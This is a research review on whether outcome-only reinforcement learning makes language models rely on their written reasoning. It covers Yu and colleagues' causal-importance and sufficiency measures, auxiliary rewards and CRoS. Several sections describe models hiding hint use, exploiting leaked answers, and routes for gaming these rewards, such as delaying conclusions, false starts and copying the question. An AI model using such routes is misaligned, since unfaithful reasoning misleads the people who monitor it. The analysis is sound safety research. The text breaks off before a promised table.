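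Mistakes in a model's written steps can be some evidence that its answer did not depend on them. If a model solving a word problem about masks writes that there are two days in a day and still gets the right number of masks, the answer evidently did not follow from that sentence as written. Rewarding correct steps teaches the model to write a better sentence, which helps a student who wants to learn the method. But if the model was not using the sentence in the first place, the reward also removes the mistake that would have revealed this to a reader.

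## What outcome-only training did to reasoning on forty puzzle tasks

Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning is worthwhile only if training on answers alone does not already make it do so. Yu and colleagues at Stanford University tested the effect of answer-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured causal importance (CIR), which is how much the model uses its own chain of reasoning, and sufficiency (SR), which is how much another reader could get from that chain.

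### Measuring causal importance

CIR is an averaged form of the early cut-off test. After each cut, which keeps only the first k tokens, the experimenter records the probability of the answer that the model gave after the whole chain. Call this probability p_k, and call the probability after all T tokens p_T. Then

CIR = average of JS(p_k, p_T) over every k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, this answer or any other, so

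JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. That maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.69 with natural ones. Yu and colleagues do not state which they used.

The table shows a made-up chain of reasoning for 17 × 24 in base 2, cut off at four points rather than after every token. Model A's answer depends on its working, while model B can produce the correct answer from the start.

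| Chain up to | A: probability of 408 | A: divergence | B: probability of 408 | B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.000 |
| 340 + 68 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 |
| = 408 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.21 | | 0.000 |

A chain also gets a higher CIR when its decisive step comes later. If model A added four phrases checking its sum, and the probability stayed at 0.95, its CIR would fall to 0.10, although it relied on the calculation just as much.

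### Measuring sufficiency

To calculate SR, a program first deletes every exact copy of the model's answer from the chain so that it can't be copied. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the remaining text to reach an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers match and 0 if they differ.

The chain in the table still contains 340 + 68 after 408 is deleted, so the verifier should reach 408 both times. A chain would score 0 if it only proposed a method (split the second number into tens and ones, multiply each part by the first number and add the results), because without the question there are no numbers to multiply.

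Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a chain can score 1 without containing every necessary step. The formula also compares the verifier's two answers with each other but not with the model's answer, so a chain that clearly led to a different answer would pass. The choice of verifier made little difference. When GPT-4.1-mini scored the same chains, the changes in SR over training correlated at 0.97 with the original changes.

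### What happened on the forty tasks

The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can score. They included small sudokus, the Tower of Hanoi, letter counting, matrix rotation, and some algebra and geometry. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, solved only some of the time, and they preferred tasks with more than two possible answers. They trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, with eight rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They repeated this with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and with Llama 3.2-3B. All four models could already follow instructions, but none had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning chains.

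Outcome-only training had no uniform effect on reliance. For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the chain short barely changed the answer. Tasks that scored higher before training tended to score higher after it, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR (1 would mean the order of the tasks had not changed).

SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where it improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with gains in SR but only 0.17 with gains in CIR, and the latter could easily be due to chance.

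On a task that applies a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to general plans with none of the intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, one of Llama's chains at the end of training read "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt. The smallest Qwen model also ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with high SR on more tasks, though its CIR was still close to zero on some. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, on five tasks, and the chains were just as uninformative.

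### A model trained to answer directly

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning. To test this, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately, keeping every other setting the same. On tasks where the reasoning model's CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer model finished 5.3 percentage points ahead on average. On tasks where either score ended high, it finished 18 points behind.

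This supports the two scores, because accuracy does not depend on how CIR or SR is calculated. The direct-answer model shows that learning these tasks did not require a chain, and the low CIR shows that the reasoning model made little use of the chain it wrote. A model that answers directly may still be able to do some work step by step. For example, it writes out a rotated matrix one token at a time, so it can work out each entry as it goes.

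### The exception in competition mathematics

When Yu and colleagues applied the same training to the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They suggest that learning these problems requires better intermediate reasoning, so the outcome reward improves the reasoning too. On problems like these, an auxiliary reward has to be compared with outcome-only training. An experimenter who compared CIR only before and after training would credit the auxiliary reward with gains that the outcome reward would have produced anyway.

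Neither score measures whether the steps are right. Yu and colleagues print a chain from the end of this training, when they considered the chains clearer and more detailed than before. The problem asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The chain also gets 4.5, but it describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, two of whose corners lie outside the region.

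### Does outcome-only training make reasoning more correct?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that outcome rewards encourage correct reasoning. For a given question, α is the chance that a correct reasoning chain ends in the right answer, and β is the chance that an incorrect one does. If α is greater than β and the group of rollouts is large, GRPO gives correct chains a positive advantage on average and incorrect chains a negative one. For example, if half the chains are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Correct chains then get an average advantage of 0.61, and incorrect ones get −0.61.

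The argument depends on the gap between α and β, which nearly disappears if a model gets the answer straight from the question. Models plausibly did this on the puzzles where CIR ended near zero, so the theorem is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results there. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, in which case training could reinforce incorrect chains.

Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is a stricter version of Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts a response only if its chain of thought is also correct. For example, if two of a model's four responses have the right answer but only one of those two has a correct chain, drawing two of the four at random gives a Pass@2 of 0.83 and a CoT-Pass@2 of 0.50.

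Earlier research had found that untrained models catch up with trained ones on Pass@K when K is large, which suggested that training only made existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained only on outcomes. But on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even poor reasoning has a fair chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

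An 8-billion-parameter model judged the chains. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each chain and manually checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems, but they call their reliance on an automated judge a key limitation.

CoT-Pass@K can also rise through accuracy alone. Suppose 30% of a model's right answers have flawed chains, and its accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while that share stays the same. The proportion of responses with a right answer and a sound chain then doubles from 28% to 56%, although right answers are no more likely to have sound chains. The share of right answers with sound chains is therefore more informative, but the evidence on it conflicts. Wen and colleagues saw this share rise steadily in their own training run, though many right answers still had flawed chains after 180 training steps. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter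 mathematics model and found that about 30% of its right answers still had flawed chains as accuracy rose.

Both groups trained on the same collection of mathematics problems, so the task cannot explain this difference, but the different starting models or judges could. Ding and colleagues found that many judges were too strict, marking chains as flawed over details such as unsimplified fractions. To discourage flawed chains, they used a process reward that gave 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with a flawed chain, and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced the share of flawed chains and raised accuracy on both AIME papers.

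### Hints and outcome-only training

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* suggests why outcome-only training might make models acknowledge hints more often, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments before the rate levelled off. Discussing a hint openly lets the model weigh it against other evidence, which can lead to better answers. By contrast, a reward model trained on people's preferences may score short, confident explanations higher.

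*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found a similar rise and levelling-off in two small reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. Another model read each chain of thought and judged whether a planted hint had affected the answer. Its score was the share of affected cases it caught, multiplied by the share of unaffected cases it correctly judged unaffected. With only mathematics as training data, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell 0.04 below that peak. With a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following tasks, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09, so the levelling-off depends partly on the training data. Measuring later change from the best early result also exaggerates the levelling-off somewhat, because it inflates the first gain and reduces the second.

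Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a decline instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, the model's chains of thought mentioned the hint in a smaller share of the cases where it followed the hint. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right three times in four. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. When they changed the guess in either the question or the chain of thought, the change in the question came to affect the answer more. In this experiment the outcome reward encouraged copying the guess, which earned an average reward of 0.75 per question without any arithmetic.

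In their most successful remedy, they kept the same reward but changed the update so that only the tokens in the chain contributed directly to it. After this training, about 90% of the mathematics model's hint-following chains contained the hinted value, and accuracy without hints matched that of ordinary training. A process reward is therefore not the only way to improve on the baseline.

A model that mentions a hint more often does not necessarily rely more on its chain of reasoning. In Xiong and colleagues' models, higher hint scores went with more attention from the answer to the question and less from the answer to the chain. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer. They also ran a more direct test, in which they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the answer changed to match. For one of the two models, success on this test rose and fell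 with the hint score on most tasks, but for the other the relationship was uneven.

### Continuing from planted reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether models stay consistent with reasoning that someone else has begun. Each model had to continue from a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, planted at the start of its reasoning. To pass, a model had to give reasoning and an answer that agreed, both with and without the planted argument, unless it openly explained a change of position. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. The benchmark has 7,186 items on subjects from mathematics and programming to law, and 12 open models failed on 49.7% of the cases that counted.

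Han and colleagues also compared released versions of two model families at different stages of training. The table gives the share of cases each version passed.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

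Reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score by more than 10 points in both families, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model hardly changed it. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards that depend on format and correct answers but not on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

A model fails the test if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower a model's score simply by making it better at catching errors. Among the 12 models in the main test, however, the most common failure was a mismatch within the response after the planted argument, such as correcting the error without saying so.

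### How far tasks and measures explain the disagreement

Wen and colleagues measured whether chains were correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model used them. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed that both properties can change at the same time in opposite directions. Their models were given a picture, wrote about its quality and scored it. The outcome reward depended on how close that score was to the average human rating.

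Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. When Li and colleagues replaced each reasoning chain with one about a different picture, the correlation dropped to 0.05. After training, it was 0.89 with the model's own chains and still 0.81 with the wrong ones, so the chains had much less influence on the scores. Yet the chains had become more useful, since giving the untrained model the trained model's chains for the same pictures raised its correlation from 0.60 to 0.88. A 32-billion-parameter model remained more dependent on its chains after training, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39 when it was given the wrong ones.

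Replacing the chain with filler text did no harm even before training. The swaps therefore show how easily a wrong chain could mislead the model, rather than how much the model needed a chain. It could always judge the quality directly from the picture, much as Qwen2.5-3B could rotate a matrix without describing the steps.

Much of the variation between tasks comes from whether the model needs written reasoning to answer correctly. If it doesn't, outcome-only training can raise accuracy while leaving the answer largely independent of the chain of thought. On tasks that do require written reasoning, such as hard mathematics, the same reward can make the model rely on it more.

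Some of the disagreement remains. Wen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both measured how often right answers in mathematics came with flawed chains, but they found different trends. Jia and colleagues saw hint acknowledgement fall during mathematics training, while Xiong and colleagues saw it rise and then stall. The starting models may matter in the second case, since Xiong and colleagues began with models that had already learned to write long chains and Jia and colleagues did not. Han and colleagues' results also varied with the training before reinforcement learning, and on the forty puzzles the scores before training partly predicted the scores after it. A fair test of an auxiliary reward therefore needs an outcome-only run from the same starting model on the same task.

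## Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

On puzzles where outcome-only training leaves the chain unused, Yu and colleagues tried rewarding the model for using it. In separate runs, they added a reward for one of their own two measures, causal importance (CIR) or sufficiency (SR). CIR rises when cutting the chain short changes the probability of the answer. SR is 1 when another model gives the same answer from the chain alone as from the chain and question together. They report that both rewards made chains more useful to the model and clearer to a reader, without lowering final accuracy.

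### The two combined rewards

Both rewards are plain sums:

total reward = outcome reward + α × SR

total reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

Yu and colleagues tried several values for the weights α and β and found the best trade-off with both at 1.0. The only other value they name is 0.8, which they used for some repeat runs with CIR.

Computing CIR after every token would be slow, because the model must evaluate its answer again at each cut. During training, CIR is therefore the average of the divergences at ten evenly spaced cuts in each chain. The model being trained supplies the probabilities for CIR, but SR needs an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, to read every chain twice. With four rollouts per question, one pass over 20,000 questions takes 160,000 readings. The experiments usually use eight rollouts per question, and the number was halved here because of the cost of these readings.

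Yu and colleagues did not make either reward conditional on a correct answer, so wrong answers can earn them too. The table shows how this affects a group of four rollouts when α is 1.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | SR | Total | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, clear chain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Right answer, unclear chain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
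| Wrong answer, clear chain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, unclear chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

A wrong answer with a clear reasoning chain receives the same reward as a correct answer with an unclear one. Reasoning Gym's graders can also give scores between 0 and 1, so an answer that scores 0.5 and has a clear chain receives 1.5, while a fully correct answer with an unclear chain receives 1.

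With CIR at a weight of 1, a wrong answer never outranks a fully right one.

### Scores and accuracy during training

Yu and colleagues plotted CIR, SR and accuracy during training, alongside a run with only the outcome reward. Rewarding either CIR or SR raised that score, and generally the other as well. Accuracy ended close to that of the outcome-only run. When they repeated the CIR experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, both scores stayed above those of the outcome-only run throughout.

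In the main CIR experiment, the outcome-only run finished with a small lead in accuracy. To test whether the lead was real, the researchers trained three more models with different random seeds and a weight of 0.8, and averaged accuracy over eight responses per question. The final accuracy matched that of outcome-only training, but the outcome-only model learned faster early on and was already ahead by step 30. The table above suggests this may be because outcome-only training reinforces both right answers equally, while the combined reward reinforces a right answer less when its auxiliary score is low.

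In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yu and colleagues write that their remedies restore trustworthy reasoning "without sacrificing accuracy". This is a fair reading of the final results for CIR, although the repeat runs used a weight of 0.8 rather than the recommended 1.0, and three runs are too few to rule out a loss of a point or two. The evidence for SR is weaker, because Yu and colleagues ran no extra seeds (the outside model's fees were too high) and halving the number of rollouts may itself have affected accuracy.

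Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, which is unsurprising because neither score contains information about the right answer. Yu and colleagues argue that the rewards are still useful there because they discourage empty chains. But the outcome reward is zero for nearly every rollout on these tasks, so the auxiliary score almost entirely determines what the model learns. These are also the tasks where the model's reasoning is least likely to be right.

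### Did the model use its chains more, or only score better?

Early commitment to an answer is informative before anyone uses it as a training signal. *CIR* resembles a measure in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which tests whether a model already earns its reward when its chain of thought is cut short. On programming tasks, models that had learned to exploit a loophole passed the tests even when the chain was cut early, while other models passed only when it was cut near the end.

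Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose index numbers secretly gave the answers, and tracked how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were as its chain progressed. A score based on this concentration ranked a response that depended on the leaked answer above one that did not in 87% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. The figure was 78% with an open hint from a professor, and 64% on programming questions with such a hint. Low CIR is therefore a reasonable warning sign of a shortcut, but its reliability varies by setting.

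A high CIR score is less informative once CIR is part of the reward, because training selects whatever raises it. *LIFT* (2025) avoids this problem by training with a different intervention and keeping a truncation score as a separate test. The closest equivalent in Yu and colleagues' study is the effect of each reward on the other score. The SR reward does not use the trained model's probabilities, so a rise in CIR under that reward is not a direct result of optimising CIR. The rise may occur because a model that writes out its intermediate results also comes to use them, but longer chains could also produce it.

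A model that relies more on its chain of thought does not necessarily acknowledge hints more often. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Yet hiding the chain of thought while the model produced its answer changed the answer probabilities less in Qwen3-8B. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure ranks the models in the wrong order, but the two models may simply differ in both reliance and acknowledgement.

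### Copying the question into the chain

SR also has a loophole. If the chain for 17 × 24 begins by restating the question, the outside model can calculate 408 without being shown the question separately. The two readings then match even if the rest of the chain is useless. The outside model's instructions are to follow the chain and add no knowledge of its own, but a language model may not obey them.

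Yu and colleagues therefore designed a stricter score, SR−, which they used only for evaluation. To compute it, they removed paraphrases of the question as well as copies of the answer before the outside model read the chain. SR− also rose under the auxiliary rewards, so copying the question does not explain the whole gain. Removing the question can be too strict, though. For example, a chain that transforms a matrix step by step has to start from the given matrix, and without that line a reader may be unable to follow valid reasoning.

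Two other loopholes remain in both versions. The program deletes only exact copies of the answer, so it would delete "408" but leave "four hundred and eight". The outside model is also instructed to reply that it found no answer when a chain gives it too little information, and under the published formula, two such replies match and earn an SR of 1. Vague chains scored close to zero in practice, so either the code handles this reply separately or the outside model usually attempted an answer when it had the question.

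### More steps and calculations, but are they right?

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether chains contained concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. Both auxiliary rewards made steps and calculations more common than in the starting model or after training it to imitate expert chains. Wording was less varied than after imitation. This suggests that the rewards pushed chains towards a narrower set of forms, though that matters little if the steps are good.

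GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was also the reader that assigned the SR reward, so its check of the SR-trained model is not fully independent. More importantly, it recorded whether calculations were present, but not whether they were correct or relevant.

Yu and colleagues print reasoning chains from the trained models that show both real improvement and empty detail. Asked to rotate a matrix by 810 degrees, the outcome-only model described a method and stopped. The SR-trained model reduced this to a 90-degree turn, wrote out the transposed matrix, reversed its rows and got the right result. The CIR-trained model also got the right result, but without writing out the intermediate matrix.

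On a puzzle about making a binary string alternate between 0 and 1, the SR-trained model counted ten swaps for each of two target patterns, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Three swaps are enough for the string it quoted. On a hexadecimal arithmetic problem, the same model added two large numbers and then answered −0xa, which has no visible connection to the sum. The CIR-trained model wrote out a binary string for 102,202,527 and gave the number of ones as 16, although the string had far fewer and the correct count is 17.

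A checker that looks for steps and calculations would probably accept all these chains. In the hexadecimal example, the answer did not follow from the written sum, so the added calculation is not evidence that the model relied more on its written reasoning.

### Longer chains

Chain length is a simpler explanation for some of the gains. In the smallest Qwen model, it had a correlation of 0.70 with CIR and 0.59 with SR. Such a correlation is almost inevitable among the shortest chains, because a few words of placeholder text contain no reasoning for the answer to depend on or for the outside model to use. In longer chains, extra text can raise SR by including more of the numbers a reader needs, and CIR by putting more words before the conclusion.

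The length of a chain is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined 1,303 chains that annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The number of steps separated the two groups with a score of 0.575, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the answer was wrong separated them with a score of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic faithfulness measures. A control run with a bonus for length alone would show how much of the rise in CIR and SR comes from longer chains.

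A CIR reward can also make chains shorter. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team at the University of North Carolina, trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle. With the CIR reward, its chains on new puzzles averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 after outcome-only training. An automated judge rated 31% of the steps as informative, compared with 52% after outcome-only training, and found that only 30% of the CIR-trained chains explicitly derived their answer. This happened even though only correct rollouts could earn the bonus. Adding SR to the CIR reward raised the average length to 1,376 tokens, but accuracy on the new puzzles stayed below that of outcome-only training.

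The starting points may explain why the two teams saw different effects. At Stanford, outcome-only training had often reduced chains to a sentence or two, so there was little left to cut. The Gemma model wrote long chains, and a model can raise CIR by removing text that makes the answer predictable early. In both cases, the score depends on how much of the chain comes before the answer becomes predictable.

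### Withholding the conclusion until the end

The table shows this calculation for four invented chains, using ten cuts and base-2 logarithms. The model assigns these probabilities to its own final answer after each tenth of the chain.

| What the chain does | Probability of its answer at the ten cuts | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer, then checks it at length | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, then 0.95 seven times | 0.08 |
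| Discusses the method at length, then works out the answer | 0.10 seven times, then 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Starts with a wrong guess, then gives an answer the model knew all along | 0.10 five times, then 0.95 five times | 0.31 |
| Announces an arbitrary number in its last line | 0 nine times, then 0.95 | 0.77 |

Delaying the same calculation makes CIR more than five times as high in the second chain as in the first. The third chain comes from a model that could have answered correctly at once. Leaving the answer out of the text would not be enough to raise this model's CIR, because it would still give 408 a high probability when the chain is cut off. It has to write something that temporarily lowers that probability, such as a false start. The highest CIR is for a guess that nobody could have predicted from the question or the chain.

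GRPO makes this route easy to find. The same model scores all the rollouts in a group, so differences in CIR within the group can come only from the text of the rollouts. Chains that contain necessary reasoning before the conclusion will score well, as intended, but so will chains that postpone the conclusion for no good reason. The outcome reward discourages arbitrary answers only in groups where some rollouts are correct.

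Moving a single sentence can change a score of this kind. In *CRoS*, the researchers inserted one sentence that revealed the answer and left every other step unchanged. The early cut-off score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put the sentence. That score counts changed answers while CIR compares probabilities, but both average over cuts, so CIR should also be sensitive to position.

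One of the Stanford team's sample chains looks like the last row of the table. On the binary-string puzzle, the CIR-trained model wrote that it would fill two lists, produced about forty apparently arbitrary numbers such as 992 and 210, and ended with "The answer is: 557". Each list had only about twenty entries, so 557 swaps cannot be right for a string of that length. On a problem from the board game Go, the model's whole chain was one sentence that named a move at the end. A chain like either of these could earn a high CIR because no earlier part reveals the answer, though two examples don't show how common such chains were.

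The reported checks rule out only part of this explanation. SR rose under the CIR reward, which counts against the possibility that chains simply state an answer in the last line. The program deletes that answer, so the outside model would have nothing to work from. The average chain must therefore have gained some content. But a chain can contain everything a reader needs and still state its conclusion only at the end, and neither SR, SR−, nor the check for steps and calculations takes order into account.

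Knowing when a model commits to its answer also does little to show whether its chain delays stating that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often the model had committed by the middle of the chain, and how closely the moment of commitment matched the moment when the chain stated the answer. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between these two measures was 0.05.

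Inserting a mistake in the middle of the chain would be a better test. If the CIR-trained model still reached its original answer without visibly correcting the mistake, the earlier steps probably did not determine that answer. The model's CIR could still be high if it copies the answer from the last line of its chain.

### Imitating expert chains first

Yu and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to zero: rotating matrices, manipulating matrices, counting binary ones, bitwise arithmetic, small sudokus, futoshiki, Go problems, and finding distances in a grid of zeros and ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions before training it with the outcome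 reward alone. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Expert chains imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without imitation, CIR fell from about 0.1 and SR from about 0.2 during outcome-only training. After imitation, both scores rose during the same training. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of chains. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, imitating 8 or 64 expert chains also raised both scores, and outcome-only training largely preserved the gains.

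Even the smallest sets, of two or eight examples, had a striking effect. So few examples can hardly teach a model to solve eight kinds of puzzle, but they can show it what a worked solution looks like. This suggests that the model could already write clearer reasoning chains and that outcome-only training had not rewarded it for doing so. Yu and colleagues had suspected instead that the model could not reliably produce the necessary reasoning, because such chains were too unlike what it normally wrote.

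The accuracy gains from larger sets probably have a different source. An expert chain shows how to solve the task, whereas CIR and SR only score what the model writes. This gives imitation an advantage where the starting model almost never succeeds, since the auxiliary rewards did not reliably improve accuracy there. We also cannot credit all of the rise from 30% to as much as 63% to greater reliance on reasoning, because some of it may be knowledge passed on from o3-mini.

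Imitation does not reward CIR directly, so the rise to 0.4 is better evidence of increased reliance than the same rise under a CIR reward would be. Longer chains and later conclusions could still have contributed to the rise, since expert solutions are longer than the collapsed chains they replaced, and a solution written for a student naturally puts its conclusion last. Going from 64 to 512 example chains raised SR by another 0.1 and left CIR about the same, so the additional examples made the text clearer to a reader without making the answer depend on it more.

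Imitation followed by reinforcement learning does not always help either. It lowered scores on Han and colleagues' planted-reasoning test, although that test, unlike CIR, penalises a model for openly rejecting a planted error. The expert-trained Qwen model has a higher CIR, and running the planted-reasoning test on it would show whether its answers also follow from its written steps.

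## Rewarding chains whose step order matters

When a CIR reward made a Gemma model's chains shorter and emptier, Yu, Chen and colleagues at the University of North Carolina attributed this to how CIR tests a chain, which is by cutting it or inserting a mistake. Cutting removes information as well as reasoning, so the answer may change only because a fact is missing, and inserting a mistake adds false information. They proposed CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs, where CoT stands for chain of thought), which shuffles a chain's steps but leaves the steps themselves unchanged. A chain scores well if the shuffling makes the model's answer less likely.

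### How cutting and corrupting shape a chain

A reward based on the early cut-off test favoured chains with little useful text, as CIR did. When Yu, Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of cuts that changed the answer, chains averaged only 350 tokens, and 27% explicitly derived their answer. With CRoS, chains averaged 1,762 tokens, nearly as many as after outcome-only training, and 74% derived their answer.

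With a reward for inserted mistakes, the model is rewarded when an error inserted into one step changes its final answer, so it loses reward if it notices and fixes the error. After training with this reward, words such as "wait" and "actually", which often mark a correction, appeared in 12% of chains, compared with 18% after outcome-only training. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, 31% of steps contained a calculation, compared with 80% after outcome-only training and 74% with CRoS.

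A separate test of the scores themselves is less convincing. The inserted-mistake score ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12, depending on where a sentence revealing the answer stood in the chain. The researchers take the narrower range as a sign that CRoS is more stable. But the widths of the ranges are not comparable, because one score is a share of changed answers and the other is a difference in log-probabilities. The highest CRoS score was about 70% above the lowest, compared with 50% for the inserted-mistake score.

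### Scoring a shuffled chain

CRoS treats each non-empty line as a step. A chain for 17 × 24 might have four:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 68
3. 340 + 68 = 408
4. The answer is 408

A shuffle that barely changes the order would test very little, so the program measures each one with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of steps in their original order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal. The program draws random orders until it finds one with a τ of at most 0.3. If none of 200 draws qualifies, it uses the one with the lowest τ. Four steps form six pairs, and at least three of them must be reversed to meet the limit. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 reverses exactly three, which gives a τ of 0. Swapping only the first two steps gives 0.67, which is too high. The program uses two shuffles per chain and excludes chains with fewer than four steps.

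A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, then reads the question with each version of the chain and assigns a probability to the original answer. The score is

F = log-probability after the original chain − average log-probability after the shuffled chains

If an answer has several tokens, each log-probability is averaged over them. Suppose 408 is a single token with a probability of 0.90 after the original chain, and 0.60 and 0.45 after the two shuffled versions. With natural logarithms, F is −0.105 − (−0.511 − 0.799)/2 = 0.55.

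### Ranking the correct rollouts

The size of F varies from question to question, so Yu, Chen and colleagues rank the correct rollouts in each group instead of using F directly. The lowest-ranked one gets −0.3, the highest gets 0.3, and the others get evenly spaced values in between. A lone correct rollout gets 0, as do all wrong ones. The combined reward is

total reward = outcome reward + 0.2 × format reward + rank reward

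The format reward is 1 if the response consists of one chain followed by one answer. A rollout with a wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.2 and one with a right answer at least 0.7, so wrong answers always score lower than right ones. The table shows an invented group of four rollouts, all in the correct format.

| Rollout | F | Rank reward | Total | Advantage | Advantage without the rank reward |
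|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| B, right | 0.20 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| C, right | 0.05 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.58 |
| D, wrong | not ranked | 0 | 0.2 | −1.56 | −1.73 |

Training makes rollout C slightly less likely, although its answer is right. If every rollout in a group is right, the update makes half of them less likely. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores, so scores 0.001 apart produce the same update as scores one point apart. The researchers report no control run with random ranks.

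### Accuracy on trained and unseen puzzles

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 12,000 AIW and Survo puzzles. AIW puzzles are questions about numbers of siblings, friends or colleagues, and Survo puzzles are grids to fill in so that the rows and columns add up to given sums. They tested the model on new examples of both and on five kinds of puzzle it had not seen in training, including Countdown and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They chose these five because writing out reasoning improved accuracy on them.

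The table gives percentages. The two columns for unseen puzzles come from a first test with 100 problems of each kind and a later one with 500 of each. CoT-Pass@K, which counts only correct answers with sound reasoning chains, is averaged over five values of K from 1 to 128. Only correct rollouts received auxiliary rewards.

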